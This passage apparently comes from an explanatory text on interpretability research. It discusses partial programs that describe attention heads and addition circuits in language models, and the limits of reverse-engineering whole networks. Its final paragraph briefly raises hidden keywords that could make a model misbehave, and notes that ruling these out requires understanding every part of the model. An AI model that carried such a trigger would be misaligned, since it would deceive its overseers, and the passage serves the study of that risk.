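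Still, a long list of facts can have a short procedure for looking them up, as a telephone directory does. The pattern-completing heads in Llama work with arbitrary words, and the two paths for addition handle many pairs of numbers. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strong against a complete translation that one person could read, but weaker against programs for particular parts of a model. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that current research mostly addresses such fragments of the larger goal of reverse-engineering a network.

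Partial programs can be useful if researchers test them. Hayes and colleagues' programs are wrong about many heads, but each one makes definite predictions, and anyone can put it into the model and measure how much worse the model performs. Goworek and colleagues add that language models don't need to be better than people at this work to help with it, because much of it is repetitive inspection. Hayes and colleagues hope for a complete symbolic description of a language model, but their current results are far from one. They replaced only attention weights, so the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a typical transformer's weights, remained untranslated.

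How much of a model researchers need to understand depends on the claim they want to make. To show that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without carrying a digit, they only need to understand the parts that produce the answer. But if they wanted to show that no keyword makes a model misbehave, they would have to rule one out in every part of the model, including the parts nobody has interpreted.
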